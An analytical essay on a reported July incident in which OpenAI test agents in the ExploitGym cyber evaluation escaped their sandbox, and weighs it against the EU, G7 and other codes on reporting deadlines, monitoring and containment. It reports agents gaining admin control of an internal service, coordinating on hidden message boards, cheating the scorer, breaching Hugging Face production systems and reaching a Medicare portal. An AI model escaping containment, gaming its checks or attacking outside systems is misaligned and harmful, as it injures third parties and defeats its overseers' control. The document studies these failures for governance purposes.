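In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can write working attacks on flawed software. The models ran as agents in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an internal research model the company never meant to release did most of what followed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, played a smaller part.

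The agents left messages for one another on an internal service, got onto the internet on 8 July and looked for answers to their test tasks. They guessed that Hugging Face might have some. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 1,200 agents were involved, according to Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026). Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task, and they then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept it. Nobody had told the agents to attack another company, so this was a loss of control rather than misuse, and checks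 on customers could not have prevented it.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, and it told Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July.

### What the codes ask of a model under test

The codes differ a good deal in how far they cover a model that nobody can buy yet:

| Code | Main duties for a model under test |
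|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Protect unreleased weights; red-teaming is tied to public release |
| G7 | Test in secure environments at several checkpoints |
| Seoul | Assess risks before and during training, as appropriate; stop if the risk is intolerable |
| EU | Lighter tests during development, sandboxes, intrusion detection and incident reports |
| White House Accord, signed later | Ensure that models don't access systems "in unintended ways" |

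OpenAI used sandboxes, but the EU code's rule on sandboxes covers self-copying rather than attacks on other companies. The G7 code's call for a "secure" environment fits the case better, although it doesn't specify what the environment has to withstand.

The EU code's preference for testing models with few safeguards can make a test more dangerous. OpenAI's tests followed that approach. They had no filters on dangerous requests and, in some runs, used far more computing effort than customers can buy. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's instructions and software could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. A company that removes those protections to get an accurate score therefore needs a much stronger sandbox. The EU code requires both good elicitation and sandboxes, but it should also require stronger sandboxes as companies remove more safeguards.

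Test design was another problem, since a persistent agent with an impossible task has little left to try except cheating. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and its creators had warned that some might be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

None of the codes calls for developers to check that a task has a solution. The EU code's standards for evaluations mainly concern whether results are accurate. A developer could ask each task's author for a working solution and drop any task without one. Tasks beyond today's models could stay, as long as someone has shown that they can be solved.

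### Two warnings before the attack

On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using an internal service as a message board, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

The service failed late on 4 July, and the next day staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. Staff took it offline, repaired the weaknesses they had found and reported one to the software's developer on 6 July. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the following day agents were on the internet again.

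The first breach is not strong evidence that OpenAI neglected its duties, because the agents exploited a flaw that the software's developer didn't know about. Resuming the tests so quickly is harder to defend. OpenAI had just learned that its agents could take over part of the test environment, so it had good reason to doubt that the environment was secure in the G7 code's sense.

The EU code requires intrusion detection and a team that responds to alerts. OpenAI had both, and they caught the problem twice before the attack. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. The EU code's rules on responsibility should prevent this kind of failure to get information to the people who need it. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs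 weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

Neither the EU code nor the G7 code explicitly requires a company to watch what a model is doing during a test, beyond ordinary network security. The EU code's duty to monitor how a model behaves and how people use it begins when the model goes on the market, and the G7's begins after deployment.

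OpenAI did monitor some models' chains of thought before the attack, but mainly those of agents that write code for its staff. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attacking agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, though OpenAI made the claim already knowing what the attack looked like. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June the staff who received one let the test continue.

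### Whether the EU's five-day deadline applied

The EU code sets a five-day deadline for first reports of serious cybersecurity breaches. Counting from 20 July, OpenAI's report was due by 25 July. The rule also covers models in development, so OpenAI had promised to report even though the models were under test.

It is less clear whether the AI Act required a report. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the duty to report serious incidents in Article 55 applies once a model is on the market. The model that did most of the damage was never on the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the Act generally exempts testing before release, except for tests under real-world conditions. An accidental escape doesn't fit the exception for real-world tests well, because OpenAI never planned to test its agents on Hugging Face's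 systems.

The argument is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale. One of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face production system, and another copied part of a private dataset into a public one. The underlying model was the same one customers use. OpenAI could object that it was testing the model with weaker safeguards than customers get, but a company shouldn't escape the duty by switching off the safeguards.

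Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also considers the attack reportable under the Act, but warns that future incidents may not be. If the internal model had acted alone, Hugging Face would have suffered much the same damage, but OpenAI would have had a stronger case for not reporting the attack. A company could therefore reduce its legal duties by running its riskiest tests only on models it never sells.

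The deadline also depends on which event starts it:

| Possible start | What OpenAI knew | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal service | 10 July |
| 19 July | A new alert showed unexpected behaviour linked to ExploitGym | 24 July |
| 20 July | Its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | 25 July |

The last date is the natural one for the attack itself. It is debatable whether the events of 5 July were already a serious breach. The code's examples, theft of weights and a model copying itself to outside systems, begin on the developer's network, so a breach there can count as serious. But OpenAI could reasonably have thought it had contained this one.

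If OpenAI had treated 5 July as the start, its report would have been due the day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The European Commission could not have ordered OpenAI to act, because its enforcement powers began only in August. But someone would have had to write down what the agents had done and why, and senior staff might then have learned about the message board in time. The EU code has no short deadline for reporting near misses, and this case is a good argument for adding one.

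### Whether OpenAI filed a report

No filing about the Hugging Face attack appears to be public. But according to officials cited by The Indian Express, OpenAI briefed the Commission before the company's 21 July announcement, which would have been at least four days before the deadline.

OpenAI's briefing may not have counted as a report under the code, which specifies what a first report must contain. The Commission had published a template in November 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews, the AI Office had found by October 2026 that the documents the two companies voluntarily disclosed were insufficient. OpenAI warned the Commission promptly, but outsiders can't tell whether it also supplied everything the code requires.

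In another incident, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki for software developers as a message board between 11 May and 2 July. Outside researchers discovered this and counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. In September, a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had sent a report on the incident, but he declined to say when it arrived, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026).

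The public can't check whether a company met a deadline if neither the company nor the Commission gives the date. The Commission could publish the date it received each report without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

### Warning the victim and the public

None of the codes explicitly required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face. Under the EU code, companies report to authorities, which may or may not pass the reports on. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face anyway on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response.

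This worked because Hugging Face had caught the intrusion itself. A victim that hadn't noticed would have needed a warning within hours. OpenAI says the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face system to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. A five-day deadline for telling a regulator is far too slow to help such a victim.

Hugging Face also had trouble getting help from AI models. Its staff wanted to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own servers, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The codes rightly encourage safeguards like those on the commercial models, but they don't require developers to give verified victims a quick way past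 them. A company that offers vetted access to security firms could reserve a few places for organisations under attack.

Public disclosure was also OpenAI's choice, because the codes ask for public reports on models but not on individual incidents. Within days, Anthropic, apparently prompted by OpenAI's announcement, reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had reached other organisations' systems, Hardwareluxx reports. If OpenAI had told only the AI Office, Anthropic might have taken much longer to check its own tests.

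### The Medicare portal

Reporting was slower in the Medicare case. An OpenAI agent accessed the files on 18 June, and the company reported this to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. Bot Mutiny includes the case in its tracker of incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

The EU code's deadlines cover reports to the AI Office and authorities in EU countries, so they did not apply to OpenAI's report to Australia, but they are a useful comparison. OpenAI took 10 days to tell Australia if it learned of the access on 31 August, and 40 days if it learned on 1 August. Either delay would miss the code's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach. Even the code's longest deadline, 15 days, would be met only if OpenAI learned of the access on or after 26 August.

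How serious the access was depends on what the files contained. A patient's medical history is far more sensitive than a draft user manual, and a company may need several days to find out which of these an agent opened. The EU code allows for this by letting companies send an incomplete first report and add details later. Australia could have used even a two-line warning to start checking its own records.

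Still, most of the delay came before OpenAI learned of the access, which took between 44 and 74 of the 84 days. A five-day deadline would have brought the report forward to between 6 August and 5 September, at least seven weeks after the event.

Containment makes detection much easier. If a test agent may visit only a few approved websites, a connection to a government health portal stands out. If the agent may browse freely, the same connection is one of perhaps 50,000 that day, and someone has to work out which were improper. A company that gives agents broad internet access therefore needs better monitoring, whether the agents are in training, under test or working for a customer.

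The two incidents compare as follows:

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Gap in the codes or failure to meet them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until OpenAI knew | 9 days from the start of the attack | 44 to 74 days | Mainly a gap, since no code sets a time for detecting incidents. Before the July attack, OpenAI also failed to act on warnings |
| Time from knowing to telling the victim | Same day | 10 to 40 days | Gap, because no code requires a direct warning |
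| Report to an authority | Commission informed by 21 July | Australia informed on 10 September | For Hugging Face, a failure only if the briefing lacked required content. For Medicare, a gap |

The G7 code applies beyond Europe, but it sets no deadline for reporting incidents, so a report after 84 days would satisfy it just as much as a report after two. OpenAI should have told Australia sooner, but its delay doesn't clearly break any of the codes it had accepted.

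A better rule would require a developer to warn the owner of an affected system within 24 hours of a reasonable suspicion, wherever the owner is. The warning would need to include only the time of the access, the system involved and a contact at the company. The rule would produce some false alarms, but checking a log unnecessarily harms a hospital or an agency much less than leaving an intrusion undiscovered for weeks.

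### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs on 20 July and soon blocked the test entirely. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every job that used the family of research models involved, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it found another version from the family still running. The EU code requires a register of every copy of a model's weights, and an up-to-date register should have helped OpenAI find this version sooner.

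The company then announced changes in four areas:

- **Containment.** Code from high-risk models runs in virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network controls. These models may not reach the internet directly or through another service, apart from a controlled store of web content for specific tasks.
- **Monitoring.** OpenAI extended chain-of-thought monitoring to reinforcement learning and tests of frontier models. It aims to notify staff of concerning behaviour within 30 minutes. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.
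- **Training.** OpenAI is adding rewards that discourage unsafe behaviour. In earlier training, models had sometimes earned rewards for cheating, which reinforced the habit.
- **Incident response.** A new protocol will specify which behaviours staff must escalate, who can stop a test and who decides whether to notify affected parties.

The 30-minute rule deals most directly with what went wrong in June, because staff now have to justify continuing a test rather than halting it. The incident protocol is less complete because it covers notifying victims only "where appropriate", which could allow another delay like the one in the Medicare case. In September, OpenAI also planned to develop standards for when and how to disclose such incidents, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). Those standards would be much more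 useful if they set a disclosure deadline in hours.

OpenAI's account of the attack is detailed and often unflattering, and METR and Redwood Research checked part of it. They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes otherwise. But they had only six days on site, and their investigation covered the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. They could not establish whether changes announced the same day would work.

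The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. Investigators would look for the training that reinforced the behaviour and judge whether the developer's remedies address it. METR says this could take weeks or months, so it suggests first publishing basic facts from a narrower inquiry. The EU code requires companies to investigate serious incidents but doesn't require an independent investigation. After the July attack, outsiders could examine the agents' behaviour only because OpenAI agreed to give them access.
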